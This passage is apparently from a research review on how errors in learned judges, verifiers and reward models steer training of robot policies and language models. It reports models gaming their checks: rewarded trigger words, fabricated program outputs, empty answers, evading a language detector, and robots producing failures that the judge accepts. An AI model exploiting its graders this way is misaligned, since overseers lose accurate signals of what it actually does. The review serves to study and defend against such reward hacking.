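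The decline would be slow, because the ratio of hidden failures to successes would grow by a factor of only 0.95/0.90 per round. True success would not fall below its original 40% until the 26th refit, and judged success would keep rising towards 95% throughout. If the judge instead accepted 85% of hidden failures, slightly less than the 90% of successes it accepts, true success would continue to rise, but would still be only about 83% after ten refits. Over the few rounds that a robot experiment usually lasts, both cases would look like a plateau.

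### When the multiplication stops

The repeated multiplication depends on the attempts varying from round to round. A judge that always gives the same image the same verdict has an acceptance rate of 0 or 1 for that image, and raising 0 or 1 to a higher power leaves it unchanged, as Guan and colleagues point out. If the robot could repeat its accepted attempts exactly, they would all pass again. In both versions of the example, true success would then stay at 65.8% after the first refit, and judged success would be 100%.

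In practice, the policy learns ways of acting rather than repeating exact recordings. On each attempt, the cube starts in a different place, the gripper closes at a slightly different angle, and the judge receives a new image. The 95% in the example is therefore an average over all the images that one way of failing produces. This average may change if training alters how the robot fails, even if we would still describe the failure in the same way.

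Many robot systems also keep data from earlier rounds. In the filtered-imitation experiments of *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), successful attempts accumulate, and the policy trains on the whole collection in each round. If the robot in the example kept its old data and collected batches of equal size, it would reach about 82% after three refits with random errors, instead of 94%. With hidden failures it would reach 69%, almost the same as without the old data. Keeping old data slows the removal of obvious failures, because those accepted early stay in the collection, and it doesn't remove hidden ones.

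### Tests with random errors

Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on language models, where a program can check millions of answers and an experimenter can corrupt the checks on purpose. These models are usually trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a verifier, which acts as the judge, scores each one. GRPO then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and, unlike filtered imitation, also lowers the probability of those that score below it.

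Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random verifier errors affect this process. The average gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is proportional to T − F. If w is the probability of a wrong answer to a given problem, it changes over time roughly as

dw/dt = −η · [(T − F)/σ] · w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the scores vary within a group. As long as T exceeds F, w falls towards zero. If the two are equal, the model only drifts, and if F is larger, training makes the model worse. Random errors that leave T above F should therefore affect the speed of learning but not where it ends up. At T − F = 0.5, for example, training should need about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

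The team tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They used unit tests to judge whether each program was correct, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first try, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%.

| T | F | T − F | Solved after training |
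|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction occurred where the theory predicts. There is less evidence that random errors leave the final result unchanged, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. The theory also allows for a lasting loss when developers penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, as many do. Rad and colleagues show that learning then settles at an intermediate level, which is lower when T − F is smaller.

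In the two rows with T − F = 0.3, rejecting 70% of the correct programs did less harm than accepting 70% of the wrong ones, but the difference was only 1.4 points. The gap would be much larger in the idealised version of filtered imitation. A judge with T = 0.3 and F = 0 admits no failures, so a single perfect refit would eliminate failure. With T = 1 and F = 0.7, the same refit would multiply the odds of success by only 1.43.

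Other experiments show that tolerance for random errors varies a lot. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In one, Qwen2.5-7B improved from about 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, even though the rewards were wrong on 40% of the training questions. Without errors, it reached 76%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were wrong, although T − F was still 0.4. The sign of T − F seems to be a useful first check, but a positive value doesn't guarantee that a particular model will learn.

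### Errors planted on purpose

Egashira and colleagues studied what happens when a model can learn to trigger the verifier's errors. They had models add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, two language models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, for up to 500 steps. In each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems.

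The team then gave the verifier specific faults. One version accepted any answer within 10% of the correct value. Others accepted any answer that contained a particular word, "Certainly" or "python", even if the sum was wrong. Some versions instead rejected correct answers that contained a certain mathematical formatting mark. For comparison, the team also used random errors. It then tested every model on 500 new problems, with 16 answers to each. The table shows the share of correct answers.

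| Fault in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
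| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting answers with the formatting mark only delayed learning, since the models learned to leave the mark out. When the verifier accepted near misses, the models improved until about step 50 and then plateaued. By then the verifier was accepting almost every answer, so answers in the same group nearly always got the same score and GRPO had almost no score differences to learn from.

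The two words had very different effects because each came with its own way of answering. Models trained with "Certainly" began with that word and then mostly did the sum properly. Models trained with "python" wrote something that looked like a program, then made up its output without running it, and the number was usually wrong. Training had rewarded a style of answer that interfered with arithmetic, and the models lost almost all of their ability to solve the problems.

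To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, the team trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. It measured how often the untrained model used each phrase, and whether answers containing it were better or worse than the average answer to the same problem. Common phrases that appeared in worse-than-average answers tended to cause collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers. When the verifier rewarded it, the model began repeating its instructions, and its success rate fell to 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in equally poor answers, but in only 5.9% of answers overall, and with that trigger the model's success rate reached 89%. The model found the correct solutions first and never took up the phrase.

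Real training uses a limited number of samples, so a rare failure may disappear before the verifier has rewarded it often enough to matter. This differs from the idealised loop, in which a rare outcome grows by the same factor as a common one.

Another variation fits the multiplication rule well. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, the models no longer exploited the word, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Correct answers always passed, so they now had a clear advantage over the fake programs. At 80% acceptance, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. As in the tray example, the important comparison is between how often a particular kind of failure is accepted and how often success is.

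The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one experiment, the team halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the correct value. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. The same fault could also affect one model and not another. A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the fault did it no harm. To predict the effect of a judge's errors, a designer needs to know what the policy already tends to do.

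### Errors nobody planted

Ordinary language-model judges have produced collapses similar to those caused by planted faults, which are unusually clean. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve any answer that began like reasoning. After a model was trained with this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed. In most of those five, the model learned within about 170 steps to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

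A verifier's bias can also limit training when there is no single trick for the model to discover. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop much closer to filtered imitation, in which a model generates data, a verifier removes whatever doesn't fit its estimate of the truth, and the model trains on the rest. Filtering helps at first because it removes some of the model's random mistakes, but in the long run the model converges on the verifier's estimate, including any errors in it. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model converges but not what it converges on. The proof covers only linear regression, but the team saw the same pattern of early gains followed by a plateau or a decline when they trained an image generator and a small language model.

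However, systematic errors don't always grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models on 250 programming tasks whose standard tests, about three per task, let some incorrect programs through. These errors are fully systematic, since a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. Zhang trained another set of models on the same tasks with about a hundred different tests per task.

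In the main experiment, the weaker tests made the success rate during training look 8.4 points higher than the stronger ones did, but on new tasks the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points. False positives were about as common at the start of training as after 400 steps, and untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. In the largest group of these errors, the 55 wrong programs were all different, so there was apparently no common trick that would have worked across tasks. The wrong programs that passed were also no more likely to earn a reward than correct ones, so the reward gave them no particular advantage in training.

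Zhang's models were small and trained briefly, so larger models might still learn to exploit such tests. But the result suggests that a false positive is most dangerous when the judge approves the same behaviour, such as keeping the gripper closed, across many tasks. An error that occurs only with one particular mug on one particular shelf is less of a concern.

### When rejected successes matter

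A false negative is usually less harmful than a false positive, because it leaves out a good example instead of adding a bad one. With filtered imitation, the policy still learns from the remaining successes. Suppose the judge in the tray example, with random errors, accepted only 45% of the successes instead of 90%. Each refit would then multiply the odds of success by 1.44 instead of 2.88, and the robot would need nine refits instead of three to reach the same level. It would keep improving as long as T stayed above F.

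Policies can also learn to avoid rejection. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier reject every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated words that confused the language-detection software. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

But false negatives can still hurt training. Randomly rejecting half of the correct answers lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points, more than randomly accepting half of the wrong ones did. Verifiers' ordinary mistakes can also lower scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics verifiers in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, often because they used an unexpected format. A model trained with those mistakes repaired scored 54.5%, against 51.8% without the repair.

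The damage is greatest when successes are rare. If a robot succeeds in 2% of its attempts and makes 100 attempts per batch, a judge that accepts 90% of successes will accept none in about one batch out of six. A judge that accepts 30% will accept none in more than half of the batches. If the judge also accepts some failures in those batches, they will make up all the new training data. The robot can't learn from successes that the judge rejects. Rad and colleagues make the related point that training can't reinforce a solution the model never produces.

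Difficult tasks may be affected twice, since judges can also be less reliable on them. One verifier in the survey rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

A judge may also reject one kind of success much more often than another. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup by the rim or by the handle, and its hand hides the cup from the camera when it uses the handle. If the judge accepts 90% of the successful rim grasps but only 30% of the successful handle grasps, each refit cuts the ratio of handle grasps to rim grasps to a third of its previous value. After three refits, the ratio is 1/27 of what it was at the start. The success rate may rise throughout, so the loss may go unnoticed until the robot meets a cup it can only pick up by the handle.

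GRPO can reduce variety even without such a bias. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the most common correct solution gradually displaces the others, even though the verifier accepts them all equally. Training a policy to match its accepted attempts exactly would instead keep the correct solutions in the same proportions. Filtered imitation with an unbiased judge may therefore preserve more of a robot's different methods, though some could still disappear by chance when batches are small.

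### From arithmetic to robot arms

Acceptance rates multiply wherever a policy learns to reproduce the attempts that a judge accepted, whether or not the task involves language. This favours failures that the judge accepts about as readily as real successes, and robots make such failures too. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for robots trained by reinforcement learning: an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the attempts it competes with, so successes and wrong-object failures can increase together.

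How quickly and how far this goes may be quite different on a robot. A language model can put "Certainly" in front of any answer, while a robot has to physically create a misleading scene. That may be difficult, or it may be easier than succeeding, as when holding a cube in the tray takes one step fewer than releasing it.

The idealised loop also assumes that a policy can adjust the frequency of each outcome separately, which a robot's policy can't do. A failed attempt that ends with the gripper closed consists almost entirely of the same movements as a successful one. Training on real successes could therefore make this failure more common too, by bringing the arm to the right place more often, or it could teach the robot to let go. The formulas don't determine which effect is stronger. When Guan and colleagues used fixed acceptance rates to make predictions for a simulated robot, the predictions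 were sometimes badly wrong.

The arithmetic models also went through hundreds of small updates, each with newly generated answers, whereas a robot typically goes through a few large ones. In the tray example, true success stopped improving after two refits but would have fallen below its starting point only after 26. A robot trained by filtered imitation is therefore probably more likely to stop improving than to collapse, at least if its judge is no worse than the one in the example.

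Direct evidence about agents is still scarce. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found studies that measured errors in the verifiers used for agents, but none that tested how those errors affect the agents trained with them.

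## Robot experiments with judges that have blind spots

Two studies from October 2026 tested how a judge's errors affect robot policies trained on its output. In both, the judge has a blind spot, a recognisable kind of failure that it accepts much more often than other failures. Luo and colleagues trained a large neural network by reinforcement learning and tracked one such failure. Guan and colleagues used a much simpler policy in a loop close to filtered imitation, which let them separate the effect of how many failures the judge accepts from the effect of which ones it accepts.

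### Opening the wrong drawer

In Luo and colleagues' main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot pulls that drawer more than 20 mm further and doesn't open the middle one, the attempt is a wrong-object failure. In most other failures, the robot achieves very little. The simulator records the position of every drawer, so the team could sort attempts into these groups without relying on the judge.

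The robot used a diffusion policy, a network that starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of movements. After training on demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and another 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The team then fine-tuned it with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. Each attempt received a score between 0 and 1 at the end, and PPO made the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

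The scores came from Robometer, a reward model, which rates how well an attempt went instead of only accepting or rejecting it. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe training it on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot. They already knew that an earlier reward model, RoboReward, often gave full marks to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. In their test on a real arm, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward.

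For the drawer task, Robometer received eight images from each attempt and estimated the probability of success at the last image. Other runs began with the same policy but used a different score, the distance the middle drawer had opened, as measured by the simulator. The team tested every trained policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals of roughly 3 to 5 points either way.

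| Score used in training | Change in true success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, developers' own recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on true completion raised success and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged. Training on Robometer's scores raised success and wrong-object failures by about the same amount in each of five runs. Three further runs with each kind of score gave similar results. Someone who measured only true success would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% with Robometer's scores and had no reason to suspect that wrong-object failures were rising too.

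The developers' recipe adds Robometer's estimate of progress at every step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-object failures reached that threshold, but only 73% of the successes did.

Most of the additional wrong-object failures replaced other kinds of failure rather than successes. The team repeated the experiment with a second policy and a different cabinet layout, and compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The robot had learned to pull drawers open instead of fumbling, but it often pulled the wrong one.

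The same thing happened on a real robot. The team built a full-size copy of the simulated set-up and ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The initial policy had wrong-object failures in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on true completion in 10.0%, and those trained with Robometer in 24.2%. The gap between the two trained groups was 14.2 percentage points (interval about 4 to 25). Success was 10.8% at the start, 20.0% after training on true completion and 17.5% after training with Robometer.

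### How a good accuracy figure hid the problem

A common measure of a reward model is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On the initial policy's 512 attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance.

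The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, and the other 352 were easy to recognise:

overall AUROC = (72/424) · 0.539 + (352/424) · 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. With the second policy, Robometer did tend to score wrong-object failures above successes. Over all the attempts made before and during training, the AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 for successes against wrong-object failures.

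The team tested what Robometer was responding to by keeping the recorded images and changing the instruction. With "pick up the cup", almost every score fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle-drawer attempts slightly higher. Robometer evidently distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but neither model identified which drawer the instruction meant.

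Robometer's training data is a likely explanation. Liang and colleagues trained it to connect recordings with instructions by pairing each recording with the instruction for a different task. In most of these pairs, the instruction probably differs from the recording in the action or scene as well as the object, so a model can spot the mismatch without working out which of several similar objects the instruction names. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

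### Which outcomes become more common

In filtered imitation, each round multiplies an outcome's share by its acceptance rate. Reinforcement learning on a score has a similar rule. If training maximises the score but penalises moving away from the initial policy, the ideal result is

new share of an attempt ∝ old share · exp(score / β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. As long as the policy changes only a little, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over all attempts. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most attempts were low-scoring fumbles. Both outcomes should therefore increase, even though successes score slightly higher.

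Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had found the same condition for language models trained on human preferences. Light training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often if the reward model gives agreement a higher average score than correction. Luo and colleagues extended the idea to robots, making predictions before training them.

Their prediction depends on which attempts an outcome can replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of attempt. In their second task, a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so taking the cube in one position more often meant taking the other less often. Stacking the decoy therefore mainly replaced stacking the correct cube, and the relevant comparison was between the scores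 of those two outcomes.

Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position. When the correct cube was in the first position and a nearly identical red decoy was in the second, correct stacks scored an average of 0.55 and decoy stacks 0.67. With the cubes swapped, correct stacks scored an average of 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52. The team predicted that training would lead to more decoy stacks only in the first arrangement.

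A third arrangement also had the correct cube in the first position, but the decoy was red in some attempts and blue in others. Robometer gave very low scores to stacks with the blue decoy. Since the policy chose between positions in much the same way with either decoy, the correct cube's position had the advantage overall.

| Position of the correct cube | Decoy | Prediction for decoy stacks | Before training | After training |
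|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the last two arrangements, true success reached 88% and 84%. In the first, the robot learned to stack the wrong cube, even though the reward model and the two cubes were the same. Training on true success eliminated decoy stacks in that arrangement, so the policy was able to learn the task.

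The rule predicted the direction of a change better than its size. For the main Robometer runs on the drawer task, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the actual rise was about 10. For a separate reward based on a small classifier of true success, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, but the actual gain was 16. One reason is that the rule only models changes in how often existing kinds of attempt occur, whereas fine-tuning can create new behaviour.

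When training pushes the policy further, the highest scores matter more than the averages. The team tested this by freezing the diffusion network and training only the choice of which of 24 fixed noise patterns to start from. In one drawer run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs of this kind, which covered both tasks and two reward models.

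### A check before training, and a repair

A designer can apply the same rule before training. The initial policy makes a batch of attempts, someone labels them as successes, wrong-object failures or other failures, and the reward model scores them. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace, training will probably make these failures more common.

The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Its prediction was correct in all nine cases where Luo and colleagues applied it to full fine-tuning, and they had made seven of those predictions in advance. The labels can come from the recorded positions of objects in a simulator, but a person has to watch the videos to label a real robot's attempts. The team also applied the check to its hardware recordings, where wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared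 with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given a warning there too.

The check works only if someone thinks of the relevant failure first. It compares the scores of groups that people have defined, so it would miss a blind spot that nobody has separated from the other failures, because the scores would be averaged together.

Training more gently doesn't solve the problem. After 10 rounds, the second drawer policy's wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points and its successes by 1.1 points. After 40 rounds, the increases were 3.8 and 8.4 points. Stopping early would have reduced the harm but also sacrificed most of the benefit.

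The team's repair removes the credit a robot gets for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. It leaves the robot and the named object as they were, renders the eight images again, and passes them to the same reward model. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show both drawers closed.

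On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes kept nearly the same score. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, much like training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where training with Robometer had increased decoy stacks, training with the repaired score eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, 10.8% of trials were wrong-object failures, versus 24.2% with the original scores.

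Two controls helped to show why the method worked. Rendering the images again without moving anything back still produced many decoy stacks, so the second rendering alone didn't explain the improvement. The other control gave a score of zero whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, this reduced successes to 25 out of 512 attempts, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer.

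The repair needs no success labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and redraw each scene. The real robot benefited only because its policy had been trained in a matching simulation. A robot practising in an ordinary kitchen has no stored scene state, so the repair could not put the other drawer back and redraw the scene.

These results come from two tasks and one type of policy, with real-robot trials only on the drawer task. The policy was also trained by reinforcement learning on graded scores, whereas many robots learn by imitating accepted attempts.

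### The same number of errors on different attempts

Guan and colleagues studied a loop much closer to that kind of learning. In their simulation, a robot arm either stacks a red cube on a green one or puts it in a tray. A script controls the arm, and the policy chooses a few of the script's settings, such as where to put the cube, how far to lower it and whether to open the gripper. After every 100 attempts, they fitted the policy's probabilities to the settings from the selected attempts. This amounts to filtered imitation with a very small policy.

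They compared three ways of selecting attempts to train on. The first used true success, as recorded by the simulator. The second used a vision-language model's verdict on the final image. The third used the same model's verdicts with the errors shuffled, which kept the numbers of accepted failures and accepted successes the same but chose at random which ones were accepted. For example, if 30 of 100 attempts fail and the judge accepts nine of them, all with the cube lying behind the tray, shuffling would instead accept nine failures chosen at random from the 30.

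Shuffling keeps the number of false positives and false negatives in the batch the same, but acceptance no longer depends on how the robot failed. In Egashira and colleagues' terms, it turns systematic errors into random ones. If the policy learns better from the shuffled labels, the difference comes from which attempts the judge accepted, not how many. This comparison is exact only within a batch. After the first round, the two policies make different attempts, so the judge's error rates can also differ.

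The experiment covered two judges, two tasks and two camera positions, with five repetitions of each combination. The table shows true success after six rounds. The last column covers the kinds of failure that the judge accepted most readily in a preliminary test, and shows the difference in their number between training on the judge's own labels and training on shuffled labels.

| Judge | Task and camera | Success, judge's labels | Success, shuffled labels | Extra failures of those kinds, in points (95% interval) |
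|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tray, low front | 75.8% | 92.8% | 14.2 (6.0 to 21.4) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stack, oblique | 85.6% | 93.8% | 3.2 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stack, oblique | 87.0% | 93.6% | 3.6 (1.6 to 5.6) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tray, oblique | 83.4% | 88.2% | 6.0 (4.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stack, low front | 92.4% | 94.4% | 1.6 (−1.4 to 5.4) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tray, oblique | 96.4% | 97.0% | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) |
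| Qwen3.8-27B | Tray, low front | 94.4% | 95.0% | 0.2 (−3.2 to 3.2) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stack, low front | 95.2% | 95.2% | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.6) |

In the first setting, the judge's choice of which failures to accept lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points. The tray blocks the low front camera's view of a cube lying behind it, and in the preliminary test Qwen3-VL-8B had accepted all 17 such failures. It had also accepted every success, so selection could not make these failures rarer relative to successes. After training on the judge's own labels, the robot left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of attempts, compared with 1.2% after training on shuffled labels.

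The larger judge, Qwen3.8-27B, rejected nearly all of these failures from the same images, and its policy reached 94.4%. So the difficult camera angle alone doesn't explain the loss.

An earlier run of the first setting reached nearly the same final success rate on the tray task, 75.6%, up from about two thirds for the initial policy. But the robot also left the cube behind the tray 7.8 percentage points more often than at the start. As in the drawer task, successes and blind-spot failures both increased, this time with accept-or-reject labels.

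It was also the exception. In six other settings with a known blind spot, training on the judge's labels reduced those failures by 2 to 15 points, though usually by less than training on true labels did. Random errors at the judge's average rates did little harm in any setting, with final success rates between 94.6% and 96.4%, compared with 97.0% for true labels.

The intervals in the table's last four rows include or touch zero, so it is unclear whether shuffling makes any difference in those settings. Even in the first setting, results varied a lot between repetitions. With the judge's labels, the numbers of cubes left behind the tray in 100 final attempts were 15, 0, 10, 31 and 21.

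Guan and colleagues couldn't reliably predict these outcomes from the preliminary test. For each round, they multiplied the share of each kind of failure by its measured acceptance rate. For Qwen3.8-27B on the tray task with the oblique camera, they predicted that failures in its blind spot would fall to 0.3% of attempts, but the actual figure was 16.0%.

The acceptance rate changed during the experiments. In the preliminary test, the judge accepted these failures 45% as often as successes. This rose to 82% on the policy's first attempts and 97% by the fifth round. In another setting, it fell from 71% in the preliminary test to 7% on the first attempts. A name such as "cube at the edge of the tray" covers many different scenes, and the policy produced different ones from those the researchers had staged.

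### Fewer failures that are harder to detect

The difference between staged failures and a policy's own failures was especially clear for what Guan and colleagues call hovers, attempts that end with the gripper still holding the cube above the tray floor or the lower cube. In the preliminary test with the tray and the low front camera, Qwen3.8-27B rejected all 32 hovers, so the researchers recorded no blind spot. But when the policy practised, hovers made up 81% of the failures this judge accepted.

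The tray's rim is 20 mm above its floor. All the earlier staged hovers held the cube above the rim, with a visible gap beneath it. If the gripper holds the cube lower, the rim hides the gap and the cube appears to rest in the tray. To test this, the team staged both versions in the same 40 scenes. The judge accepted none of the 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it.

The main experiment tested whether a judge can miss a larger share of a policy's failures as the policy improves. The team trained the policy only on true successes, so that the judge's errors could not affect it, and recorded the judge's verdict on each attempt. For comparison, they kept a second policy fixed and refitted a third policy's settings to all its attempts, successful or not, to show the effect of the fitting procedure alone. The figures are averages over 20 repetitions, each with 500 attempts per policy.

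| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, share of all attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Accepted hovers, share of all attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.7% |

Training on true successes made the robot much better, and hovers that the judge accepted became far less common. But the judge now accepted half of the remaining hovers, up from just under a third, an increase of 18.9 percentage points (interval 9.7 to 28.1). Guan and colleagues call this coverage shift, because learning changes which failures reach the judge even though the judge stays the same.

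Separating the hovers by height explains almost the whole increase. The judge accepted about 86% of the untrained policy's hovers below the rim and 6% of those above it. For the trained policy, the figures were similar, at 90% and 5%. What changed was the share of each:

untrained: 0.31 · 0.86 + 0.69 · 0.06 ≈ 0.31

trained: 0.53 · 0.90 + 0.47 · 0.05 ≈ 0.50.

The trained policy's hovers were lower partly because of how the team had built the policy. They had capped its probability of opening the gripper at 98%, so a few hovers remained however well it learned. The policy also used the same range of heights whether or not it released the cube. As it learned to lower the cube further before releasing it, it therefore held the cube lower in the remaining hovers too, although the training data never included a hover.

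Refitting to all attempts also raised the judge's acceptance of hovers by 10.3 points, even though it didn't improve the robot. Selecting only true successes added another 8.6 points (interval 1.4 to 15.8). That selection may also have increased the share of hovers below the rim beyond the effect of refitting, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

The shift matters most to someone who uses the judge to monitor the robot. After training, the judge would reject hovers in about 0.9% of attempts. If the operator assumed that it still detected the initial 69% of hovers, they would estimate a true rate of 1.3% instead of 1.8%. The change is mostly good for training data, since far fewer hovers pass the judge in total. But removing the last failures would become harder, because the judge is less likely to detect each one.

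The result also shows the value of checking a judge on the policy's own attempts, as Luo and colleagues do. The untrained policy already produced many hovers below the rim, so checking the judge on the policy's first few hundred attempts would have revealed the blind spot that the staged test missed.

The evidence for coverage shift comes from one judge, one task and one camera. The team designed the experiment after seeing earlier results and reused some of the same random seeds, so it isn't an independent confirmation. A neural policy might also control the height of a held cube separately from the height of a released one. In a small pilot with a diffusion policy, only 3 of 500 attempts were hovers, too few to test the effect. After one round of filtered training, that policy's success rate rose from 77.5% to 97.0% with a vision-language judge and to 93.5% with randomly selected attempts.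 With only one run of each, the pilot is weak evidence of how much the judge's choices matter for such policies.

### Old detectors and new failures

The types of failure can also change as a robot improves. Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCoEvo*, had GPT-6 Astra study a policy's failed attempts, group them into recurring types, and write a program to detect each type. The model also wrote programs that recovered from the failures, and the policy trained on those recoveries. Over two rounds, average success rose from 79% to 93% on RoboTwin and from 79% to 91% on RoboCasa, two sets of simulated tasks. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of long household tasks, it rose from 23% to 34%.

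The team then applied the first round's detectors, unchanged, to the newly trained policy's failures. The table shows the share of these failures that the detectors assigned to the correct type.

| Benchmark | First policy's failures | New policy's failures, old detectors | New policy's failures, revised detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 97% | 54% | 96% |
| RoboTwin | 94% | 60% | 93% |
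| RoboCasa | 94% | 72% | 94% |

These detectors' task was easier than a judge's. They read the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so the drop shows how quickly knowledge of one policy's failures can become outdated even when poor camera images aren't a factor. The team also ran them only on attempts it already knew had failed, so the drop doesn't mean that they mistook more failures for successes.

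In one BEHAVIOR-1K task, a robot has to take a jar out of a cabinet, open its lid, fetch a sausage and put it inside. At first, 51% of attempts ended with the jar still in the cabinet. After one round of training, that share fell to 12%, and the lid became the main obstacle. In 40% of attempts, the robot got the jar out but didn't open it. After the second round, the robot got past the lid in 79% of attempts, and Qi and colleagues found that it now had most trouble with the sausage.

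## When a model's verdicts become its own evidence

In the robot experiments described so far, the judge stayed the same while the policy changed. But a judge can also change by learning from its own verdicts, in three ways. Designers may retrain the judge on attempts it has labelled. The judge and the policy may share weights, so that training one also changes the other. Or an agent may write a verdict into its memory and treat it as a fact in later sessions.

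### How one wrong verdict feeds back

Suppose a judge sees the cube held low in the tray by a closed gripper and gives the attempt a 55% probability of success. If the judge is retrained each round, the mistake can grow as follows:

1. The judge accepts the attempt, because 55% is above its threshold of 50%.
2. The image joins the judge's training data with the label "success".
3. Training raises the judge's score for this image and for others that look like it.
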